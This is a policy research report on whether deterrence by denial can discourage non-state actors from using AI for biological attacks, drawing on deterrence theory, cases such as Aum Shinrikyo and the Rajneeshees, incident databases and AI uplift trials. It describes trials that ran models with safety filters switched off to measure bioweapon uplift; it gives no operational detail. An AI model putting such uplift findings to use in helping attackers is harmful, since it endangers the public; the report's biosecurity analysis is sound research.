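# Can deterrence by denial work against non-state actors who would use AI for biological harm?

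## What is deterrence by denial?

Deterrence by denial means persuading someone not to attack by convincing them that the attempt would fail or would gain them too little. For example, a thief looks through a car window, sees a steering lock and an empty back seat, and walks on. Swan uses much the same example in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* and adds that the thief will probably look for an easier car. When an attacker responds by changing target, weapon, supplier or date, researchers call it displacement.

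This report is about non-state actors who would use artificial intelligence to plan a deliberate biological attack. Non-state actors are individuals, cults, terrorist groups and anyone else who does not act for a government. Governments and companies can put obstacles in their way, such as limits on AI models, checks on DNA orders and better preparation for outbreaks. Some of these obstacles may stop attempts. The question is whether they can also discourage people from trying in the first place, as a steering lock can discourage a car thief.

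### Punishment, denial and defence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. The theory grew up around nuclear weapons, and much of its vocabulary comes from *Deterrence and Defense* by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961). Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the actor afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which makes the actor expect to fail or to gain too little. Torsvoll (2017), reviewing a reissue of the book, describes nuclear weapons that could devastate an invader as the clearest case of punishment, and troops placed to make it hard for the invader to take ground as a case of denial.

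Denial threatens an attacker with less harm than punishment does, but the threat is often more believable. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares the two using a 1959 paper by Snyder. A state may hesitate to punish an attacker with nuclear weapons, because the attacker could respond in kind. It has much less reason to hesitate before resisting an invasion. An attacker can also roughly estimate the cost of facing resistance, because much information about conventional forces is public, whereas the damage from nuclear retaliation is very hard to calculate. Snyder did not think the two were perfectly distinct. For example, a DNA company that refuses a suspicious order and then calls the police contributes to both denial and punishment.

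Snyder's other distinction, between deterrence and defence, matters more for biological attacks. In the passage Yamashita quotes, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions and defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Defence therefore means stopping an attempt or limiting its harm, whether or not anyone was discouraged from trying, as when an army repels an invasion that it failed to deter. Deterrence can also work without defence, since a country with nuclear missiles and a tiny army might deter an invasion that it could never repel.

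Snyder wanted planners to judge military forces on both deterrence and defence. As Torsvoll explains, the expected loss from an attack is roughly its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Deterrence lowers the probability and defence lowers the damage. The planner then adds the cost of the preparations and looks for the smallest total. The same method suits biological security. A measure that deters nobody can still be worth its cost if it stops attacks or reduces their damage, so a weak deterrent effect would not be reason enough to scrap it.

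Denial at least partly deterred an al-Qaeda plot to destroy a New York City bridge. In 2002 a senior al-Qaeda leader asked Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver, to help. Faris inspected the bridge late that year and concluded that its security and structure made success unlikely. Early in 2003 he sent a coded message that "the weather is too hot". The Department of Justice's *Iyman Faris Sentenced for Providing Material Support to Al Qaeda* (2003) gives this account, based on Faris's own admissions. The cause is mixed, though, because Faris had also been reporting that he could not get the equipment, and the bridge's structure was presumably designed to carry traffic rather than to deter attacks.

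Successful deterrence by denial is hard to prove. Opponents rarely admit that defences deterred them, and the absence of an attack looks the same whether defences put someone off or nobody had planned one. Richard Marsh, who reviewed the 2021 essay collection *Deterrence by Denial* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, found that its case studies struggled to connect a defender's efforts with an opponent's decision to hold back. The chapter on Israel, for example, covered advances in missile defence and civil defence but did not analyse how Israel's enemies interpreted them.

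Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, describe a case on the Himalayan border in 1967 in which defence succeeded but deterrence failed. India had stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain to deny China any gains. China attacked anyway, made no inroads and withdrew. Likewise, when police break up a plot, deterrence has already failed, because the plotters thought the attempt worth making. Alex Wilner, in Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, explains that a deterred opponent still has a choice and chooses differently, while a defeated one has no choice left.

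Sin (2024) points out in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that a strike against one group can be a message to others who are still considering terrorism. So even if the arrest means that deterrence failed with the plotters, it may deter someone who was thinking of copying them.

### Why denial drew attention after 2001

By Sin's account, research on deterring terrorists began as a reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001. At first, most people dismissed the idea. The Bush administration declared in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of its 2002 National Security Strategy, that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, Fisher (2007) recalls that academics and officials widely shared this view of networks with no nation to defend.

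Trager and Zagorcheva (2005/06), in *Deterring Terrorism*, sort the pessimists' case against deterring terrorists into three claims: that terrorists are irrational, that many of them are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" to strike back at. The last two most weaken deterrence by punishment. To deter by punishment, the defender must be able to reach something the attacker values more than the attack, and the attacker must believe both the threat and the promise to hold off if they comply. A person who is unidentified, owns little, or welcomes death is hard to threaten.

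Denial can work even when the defender doesn't know who the attacker is, just as a steering lock can deter a thief the owner will never identify. Zilincik and Sweijs list this as an advantage of denial, along with two others: a defender can demonstrate a defence more easily than a willingness to retaliate, and the defence remains in place if deterrence fails. Denial may also deter people who are ready to die for a cause. The threat of death doesn't deter them, but they may still not want to die for nothing.

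Researchers dispute how well denial can deter highly motivated attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that a sufficiently motivated attacker will accept even a small chance of success. They reply that terrorist groups usually have ranked goals and pick strategies that serve them, and that parts of a group's support system are less committed than its core and easier to deter, particularly early in a long preparation. Both points help the case for denial, since a biological plot may also need suppliers or helpers who are less committed. But the finding about ranked goals concerns groups, and Trager and Zagorcheva say it need not hold for every individual. For highly motivated groups, they mainly recommend threatening the groups' political aims rather than relying on denial. The United States and the Philippines did this when they accommodated some demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front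 on the condition that the group not help al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva's optimism about deterring terrorists therefore applies only partly to denial, and even less to a lone individual with no political programme to bargain over.

Sin distinguishes between deterring terrorism as a strategy, so that a group gives up violence, and deterring it as a tactic, so that the group gives up one kind of attack. A state can try to deter a group from pursuing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while fighting that same group by ordinary military means. This report concerns only the narrower aim, which sets a lower standard for success. A person who drops the idea of a biological attack and buys a rifle is still dangerous, but deterrence of the biological attack has worked.

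### What denial needs

Wilner lists five prerequisites for deterrence in general: a challenger rational enough to respond to threats, some shared preference for inaction, communication, a defender with the perceived capability and the resolve to act, and, ideally, a known adversary. Denial requires less, because a defence already in place needs little resolve and can discourage adversaries the defender hasn't identified. The other conditions still apply.

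The defence has to be capable, but it need not be perfect. According to Swan, the *Deterrence by Denial* editors think defences only have to be good enough to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or won't be worth it. Strictly, then, a defence can deter just by looking effective, as a dummy camera may scare off thieves for years. But a bluff gives no protection once someone tests it, and with biological weapons a single successful test could be a catastrophe.

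The actor also has to know about the defence. Zilincik and Sweijs note that some measures, such as concealed defences and public education about terrorism, don't affect adversaries because adversaries never notice them. A hidden alarm, for example, can catch burglars without discouraging them. But the details that would make a defence convincing may also help someone get around it. A company can limit this risk by announcing that it checks its customers without publishing how.

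Finally, the actor has to weigh the chance of success and let it affect the decision. The actor need not be perfectly rational; Trager and Zagorcheva require only that calculations of cost and benefit sufficiently influence the decision. How far the odds must fall before someone gives up depends on what they hope to gain and what they would lose by failing. Emotions also matter. Zilincik and Sweijs argue that an attacker who finds the way blocked may feel resignation and stop, or may get angry, and anger tends to make people bolder and more optimistic about winning.

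### The dispute over the word

Scholars disagree about what "denial" covers. Sin describes how, after 2001, they broadened it to include preventing specific actions, strengthening defences, and resilience, which is the ability to detect, contain and recover from an attack and so reduce what it achieves. Zilincik and Sweijs complain that the term now covers mechanisms with little in common. They define denial as frustrating an adversary's military power, in which they include terrorism, and divide it into four "logics" according to when and where the frustration happens.

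| Logic | What the defender does | Example from counterterrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Capability elimination | Keeps the attacker from having the means | Disrupting recruitment, training, finance and access to weapons |
| Operational paralysis | Keeps the attack from reaching its target | Airport controls |
| Tactical degradation | Reduces the damage at the point of attack | Roadblocks and protective walls |
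| Strategic effect reduction | Makes the attack pointless even if it does damage | Teaching the public not to overreact |

The complaint is fair, because raiding a training camp and calming the public are very different ways to change someone's mind, and success with one is no evidence that the other works. The split also applies to biology, which Zilincik and Sweijs do not discuss. Limits on AI models, checks on DNA orders and control of laboratory supplies all target the attacker's means. Outbreak preparedness mostly targets the effect of an attack, which is the idea behind "deterrence by resilience". A whole population is much harder to fortify than a bridge, so much of the work has to happen before or after the attack.

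In a chapter of *Deterrence by Denial*, John Sawyer objects to calling denial a form of deterrence. He divides the ways of preventing terrorist attacks into offence, defence and influence, and then divides influence into "bundling" and "dissuasion". Bundling is a bargain of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Punishment fits that description, but denial changes "perceptions of the ability to access and attack a given target" in the present, without any bargain. Sawyer would therefore call it "dissuasion by denial".

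Sawyer has a point about the logic of the term. Trager and Zagorcheva define a deterrence strategy as including an offer to the adversary who refrains, and a steering lock offers a thief nothing for refraining. But Wilner still treats punishment and denial as the two main forms of deterrence, and a new name would cut the subject off from the literature it draws on. This report therefore keeps the term "deterrence by denial" and adopts Sawyer's insistence on perceptions. The term applies only when someone holds back because they expect to fail or to gain too little. A supplier that turns down an order is defending against that attempt, and deterrence begins if the refusal convinces the buyer that further attempts are hopeless.

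### The AI and biology terms

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Denial depends on whether a person expects to succeed, so uplift they only believe they have can affect their decision to attempt an attack as much as real uplift.

Model safeguards are measures an AI developer takes to limit harmful use, such as refusals, automatic filters, account checks and bans. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer. An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, so the developer cannot check accounts or ban users.

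## Who has attempted biological attacks, and what stopped them?

Most of what the public knows about non-state actors and biological weapons comes from four cases: the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda around 2001, and the anthrax letters that someone posted to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001. For deterrence, it matters whether the attackers in each case gave up because they expected to fail or to gain too little, tried and failed, or kept going until the police arrested them.

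### The Rajneeshees

The Rajneeshees were followers of the Indian spiritual teacher Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who moved to the United States in 1981. The Oregon Encyclopedia describes their well-funded settlement on a 64,000-acre ranch in Wasco County, which had roughly 7,000 residents within two years and its own water system and police force. The group fought the county over land use, and its leaders planned to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election.

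According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, they planned to do so by busing in thousands of homeless people from other cities and registering them as voters, and by making local residents too ill to vote. As a trial run, members poisoned salad bars in The Dalles, the county's largest city, that September and October. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died.

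The commune's leaders withdrew their candidates and dropped the plan to poison more people in November after they saw that they could not win. Oregon's secretary of state was checking whether the new voters met the residency rules, and county residents had rallied against the commune.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to deterrence by denial, although state officials removed the benefit of the attack without knowing about it. The trial run had made hundreds of people ill, and months passed before anyone publicly linked it to the commune. But the election plan collapsed, and without it a second poisoning would have gained the leaders nothing. Fear of arrest for the poisoning probably played a smaller part, though calls for a fraud investigation may have made the leaders more careful. Several of them fled in September 1985 as evidence of arson, wiretapping and attempted murder piled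 up, and courts later convicted them of various crimes.

This kind of denial works on attackers who want something besides deaths. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) distinguishes attackers who use biological agents as a tool for a specialised purpose from those who see mass killing as the end in itself. Officials could keep the Rajneeshees from winning the election. An attacker who only wants people to die has no other goal to block, so a defender has to make the killing itself look unlikely to succeed.

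### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill people on a mass scale, and it had far more resources than the Rajneeshees. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse to tens of thousands of followers, who gave the cult a fortune and included trained scientists. The Rajneeshees gave up their plan when they saw that they would lose their election, but Aum began working on biological weapons soon after losing every seat it contested in Japan's 1990 general election.

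Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls Aum's programme the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme that anyone had uncovered, but it caused no mass casualties. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that Aum failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had alleged.

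Aum's case suggests that difficulty does not reliably discourage attackers. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Instead, it put more effort into chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Terror cult's persistence key to WMD attack*, which reports on a study of the cult by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues.

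Aum kept pursuing biological weapons after it turned to sarin. Five days before the sarin attack, members tried a biological weapon in a Tokyo subway station and failed again. The turn to sarin therefore doesn't count as even a partial success for denial, which this report judges only by whether people can be put off biological attacks.

Lack of skill is part of the explanation. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that people need "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", which the cult's members never acquired. Poor management probably hurt the cult too. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. That article is about other weapons, but the same leaders ran the biological work.

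These failings help to explain why Aum kept failing. They may also explain why it kept trying, since a group that doesn't question its leader's fantasies will struggle to notice that a project is hopeless. Aum could also survive repeated failures because it had money to spare and because the Japanese police, wary of interfering with a religious organisation, largely left it alone for years despite evidence of serious crimes. Fox News reports that Danzig and colleagues stress that terrorists need time for trial and error, which carries risk. Aum faced very little of that risk for most of its programme.

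When the police prepared to raid the cult in March 1995, Aum attacked the subway, partly to disrupt the raids. They went ahead two days later and led to the arrest of Asahara and other leaders. The prospect of failure never deterred Aum. Its biological attacks failed, and the police eventually stopped the group.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons that could kill on a very large scale, and by 1999 they had begun a small biological programme in Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission found that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian recruit with a degree in biological sciences from a Californian university, spent several months trying to produce anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The Taliban government let the group work undisturbed, but its staff and budget were tiny compared with Aum's.

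The American-led invasion in late 2001 deprived al-Qaeda of its laboratory and safe haven, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. There is no sign that al-Qaeda had a working weapon by then, or that its leaders had lost interest. Because the programme was stopped, nobody can say whether it would have failed on its own as Aum's did, though the Aum case suggests that a few more years would not have guaranteed success.

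Later jihadist groups had more territory and money but made little effort to pursue biological weapons. Markus Binder tracks such plots at START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) reports that insurgents' interest in biological weapons has been mostly exploratory, which reflects their limited technical resources. He adds that they may also have judged these weapons less valuable than the alternatives. If so, they expected too little from biological weapons and spent their effort elsewhere, which would be deterrence by denial in the sense used here. It would take interviews or captured documents to show this.

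### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax had come from.

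If the FBI was right, most of the obstacles that stopped the other groups did not apply to Ivins. He had decades of practice, worked with the material as part of his job and had no accomplices who might talk. Binder finds that sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon, and that the few on record are crimes involving insiders. Laboratory controls can make an attack harder for an insider, but the general difficulty of biology does very little to prevent one, because the insider already has the necessary skills.

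The supposed motive also fits poorly with deterrence by denial. Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of an anthrax vaccine programme and hoped a scare would revive support for it. Federal spending on biodefence did rise steeply afterwards. If they were right, the attacker wanted the country to build stronger defences, so the prospect of them would hardly have deterred him. Nobody knows why the letters stopped after two mailings.

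### What the databases count

Four cases are too few to generalise from, so researchers have tried to list every known incident. In a working paper on the twentieth century, Carus examined more than 270 alleged cases. He classed 54 as terrorist, of which he could confirm only 27, and 82 as criminal, of which he confirmed 56. He could not tell what kind of perpetrator was behind another 113, and almost all the confirmed cases in that group were anthrax hoaxes. The totals include threats and expressions of interest as well as attacks. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) also found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or rest on poor evidence.

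*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced START's Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, which recorded 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. By Binder's 2025 report, its successor held 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those used a biological agent. About half of all the biological events, including plots that never reached an attack, involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin.

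Binder's percentages imply that about 132 events involved a biological agent in some way, and that roughly one in five of these reached an attempted attack, compared with about one in two for chemical agents. This comparison exaggerates the gap because plotters explored both kinds of agent in 51 events, and a plot that explored both but used a chemical counts as a biological event but not as a biological attack. Even with all 51 removed from the biological total, biological plots reached the attack stage less often than chemical ones. That is consistent with biological attacks being harder to carry out, but it doesn't show why each plot stopped, and police stopped some of them before an attack.

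Abandoned plots matter most for deterrence, because anyone whom denial had deterred would appear among them. Binder knows of 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters gave up. In 12 of these, they went on to plan a conventional attack. One British couple began with a poison plot and moved on to a bomb. The plotters in the other 20 may have been deterred from violence altogether, or may have continued unnoticed. Research on other kinds of terrorism is a better guide to whether attackers generally switch like this when a defence blocks them.

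Binder also raises the possibility that a government might save lives by *not* pushing biological plotters towards conventional weapons, if most biological plots fail or come to police attention while conventional plots are more likely to stay hidden and kill people. This seems right for a typical amateur with a poison recipe. It seems clearly wrong for a plot that could start an epidemic, since a small chance of an enormous death toll can outweigh a large chance of a bombing. The value of deterrence therefore depends on whom it deters, and the database mostly lists amateurs.

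After Aum's subway attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism (2019)* revisits those forecasts roughly 25 years later, by which time no mass-casualty biological attack had occurred.

Even if no non-state actor has killed hundreds of people with a biological weapon in the 35 years since 1990, the annual chance of such an attack could have been substantial. If the chance was 8 percent every year, 35 years without an attack would still happen about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore barely compatible with an average of one such attack every twelve years. It does rule out one every two or three years, which contradicts the more confident forecasts of attacks. The record is also a poor guide to the future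 if the tools available to attackers are changing.

The public record is incomplete in other ways. START uses only open sources, and Binder thinks the United States accounts for 125 of its 593 events partly because American courts publish more than most. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites 2023 testimony from Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official. Alstott said the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors had tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Outsiders can't check this, but it is a reason not to treat the public list as complete.

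There are so few cases that individual ones strongly influence judgments of the risk, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats Aum as a key data point for this reason. But Aum was a very odd organisation, and a group with a calmer leader might have learned faster or given up sooner.

### Difficulty as a kind of denial

Besides government defences, the difficulty of biology has been a barrier to biological attacks. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the greatest barrier is knowledge, especially tacit knowledge, which is the know-how people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Her book draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Written instructions are not enough, because living organisms respond to small differences in handling and behave unpredictably. Even state programmes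 with very large budgets rarely got the results they expected.

Her account also ties skill to organisation and secrecy. Tacit knowledge spreads when experienced people work side by side, talk freely and stay in the same team for years. A covert programme instead splits up the work, limits who may talk to whom and avoids outside experts who could spot a mistake. If this is right, ordinary policing makes an attack harder even when it catches nobody, because hiding from the police makes a group more likely to fail. Aum is an interesting test because it failed even though the police largely left it alone.

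The difficulty of a biological attack can defeat people who try one and deter others from trying. The four cases are good evidence for the first effect. The second depends on would-be attackers knowing how hard the work is. Aum's leaders seem not to have known at the start, and years of failure did not change their minds. Perhaps many others looked into it, saw how hard it was and gave up. They would not appear in Carus's list or START's, so the lists can't show how common they are.

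The argument also applies only to weapons that could kill on a large scale. The Rajneeshees made about 750 people ill without such a weapon, so difficulty offers much weaker protection against small attacks. The difficulty can change over time, and experts disagree about how much of it remains. CNAS describes a more pessimistic camp that sees the obstacles of knowledge and technique shrinking as biotechnology improves. The next section covers whether AI is reducing them.

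### Few people want to

A simpler explanation for the rarity of attacks is that almost nobody who could carry one out wants to. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them.

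This is strong evidence about experts. Many of those PhDs are in fields with little bearing on weapons, but even a small fraction would be a great many people, and if the need for skill were the only obstacle, there should have been far more attacks by now. These people have largely overcome the difficulty, so something else must hold them back, and it is probably mostly ordinary decency. Those who are tempted also have careers to lose and can be identified by the police, so the threat of punishment may deter them rather well.

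Experts rarely want to attack, but that doesn't show that an untrained person who does want to would hold back if it became easy. Carus found abundant evidence of people who wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents, but reports that they lacked the capability. START's separate database of individuals lists 245 people who pursued or used biological agents, mostly since 1990 and often without much skill. Of the 148 people in the whole database whose education is public, 54 had some postgraduate training. The education of the other 393 is unknown, and the known cases probably overrepresent educated people, because a reporter is more likely to mention that a suspect was a doctor than that a suspect left school at sixteen.

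The two explanations are compatible. Most people with the skills lack the wish, and most people with the wish lack the skills. An attack needs both in the same person or group, so even a modest shortage of each makes the overlap tiny. The trouble is that the overlap would look equally tiny if one of the two shortages were extreme and the other mild. Batalis puts the problem to Transformer in terms of numbers: with fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, by her count, it is very hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier or something else is. (START's 28 since 1990 is higher, which shows how much the total depends on what one counts.)

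If biological attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, making biology easier would add few attackers, but if they are rare because few people have the skill, it could add many. Those attackers would come from the group that has so far tried and failed. Deterring that group requires changing its members' expectations of success, because nothing in the record suggests that they lack the motive.

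## Has AI made a biological attack look more achievable?

Deterrence by denial depends on how likely an attacker thinks success is, while the actual likelihood determines how much harm attempts do. AI could raise either one without the other. A model might give real help that no would-be attacker has heard about, or it might give hardly any while headlines convince people that attacks have become easy.

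Since 2023, researchers have run several trials of the real help, or uplift. They know much less about what would-be attackers believe.

### The first trials

In January 2024 the American research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. RAND gave twelve teams of three people up to seven weeks to plan an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two AI models. Expert judges then scored how workable each plan was. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had major flaws with or without AI.

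RAND's finding applies only to the models of 2023, which developers have since replaced several times. With four teams in each condition, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect, and the models refused some of the teams' requests. OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. About half of each group, chosen at random, could use the model as well as the internet. To reduce refusals, OpenAI gave some of them a less restricted version. The trial also found only small gains, which could have been due to chance.

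Neither trial involved laboratory work. By the spring of 2025, models had become much better at answering questions about it. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers had treated the gap between models and experts on such tests as a reason not to worry, but it had now closed. They needed to know whether a beginner with one of these models could do the laboratory work.

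### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest test of that question in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that used harmless materials to model how scientists build a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

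Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. Some signs suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

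The trial is good evidence that AI did not have a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It is also unclear whether the participants faced easier or harder conditions than an attacker would. They had a laboratory and every material they needed, which an attacker would have to find. But they worked only four hours a day for eight weeks, and the rules barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help.

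### Newer models

The trial used the best models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Since then OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has released the Claude 5 generation. Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of similar size with any of these.

There is good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, and researchers from RAND re-examined the Active Site participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 went on to use a combination that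 could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

So some of the failures that people blamed on poor manual skill were the AI's errors. The 12 out of 29 probably overstates the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Better answers from a model also do not necessarily lead to better results for the person using it.

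AI already helps a great deal with work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, which would reconcile these results with Active Site's.

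Trials with experts also show gains from AI. In April 2026, alongside its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic published results from planning trials with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. This fits with the concerns of biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer, most of whom worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A trained person can spot a model's mistakes and knows what to ask next.

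The most recent novice trial was small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from the AI company Reflection compares novices who used its Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Participants only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial could show only whether Beam adds to what people can already get elsewhere. That is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, but it doesn't show how much more AI in general helps novices than a search engine does. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

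Tests without human participants are also hard to keep up to date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026), a RAND report, finds that many test questions no longer reveal anything about the newest models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. OpenAI has moved on to other kinds of test, including one quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, with benign organisms. If models and machines come to do more of the work, a trial of how well AI teaches beginners will miss part of the change.

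### Official assessments

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. The report notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. It says it is hard to judge how much this raises the real risk, because an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

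"Could not rule out" is a low bar, and a sensible one for deciding when to add protection. OpenAI applies its "High" category to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it put GPT-5 in that category in 2025, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, so the label doesn't mean that anyone has seen a novice succeed. OpenAI put all three versions of GPT-5.6 in the same category in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

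In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. In June, it had been less sure about a more powerful model, Mythos 5, calling its judgment on new weapons much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

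These companies are assessing their own products, and they have incentives both to report danger, which advertises a powerful model, and to report safety, which makes the model easier to sell. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments. That seems right, especially for the claim about experts, where a mistake would do the most harm.

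Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, told Axios in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but described the pace of progress as very fast (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The article doesn't list her thresholds, but "most" is consistent with Anthropic's view that its models have crossed one of them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey doesn't establish whether their worry is well founded.

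### Possible or plausible?

Some specialists in unconventional weapons think the discussion has lost touch with the evidence. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that imagined AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines while Russia uses chemical weapons in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. They argue that something similar happened after 2001, when people from neighbouring or unrelated fields filled the debate with untested scenarios and drowned out the specialists. The United States was then repeatedly unprepared for the problems that did arise, such as Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear research programme.

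History largely supports their view. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Peter Bergen recalls that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States to invade Iraq. The Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, yet it produced only crude chemical weapons.

Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI may make this time different, partly because the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. That is a poor reason, because industry leaders know their models well but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and powerful-sounding products help them raise money. Bergen's better evidence is that terrorists have begun to use AI in operations. In a study from July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using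 AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of the uses they described involved weapons of mass destruction. So far, AI seems to have made these groups better at the kinds of violence they already practiced.

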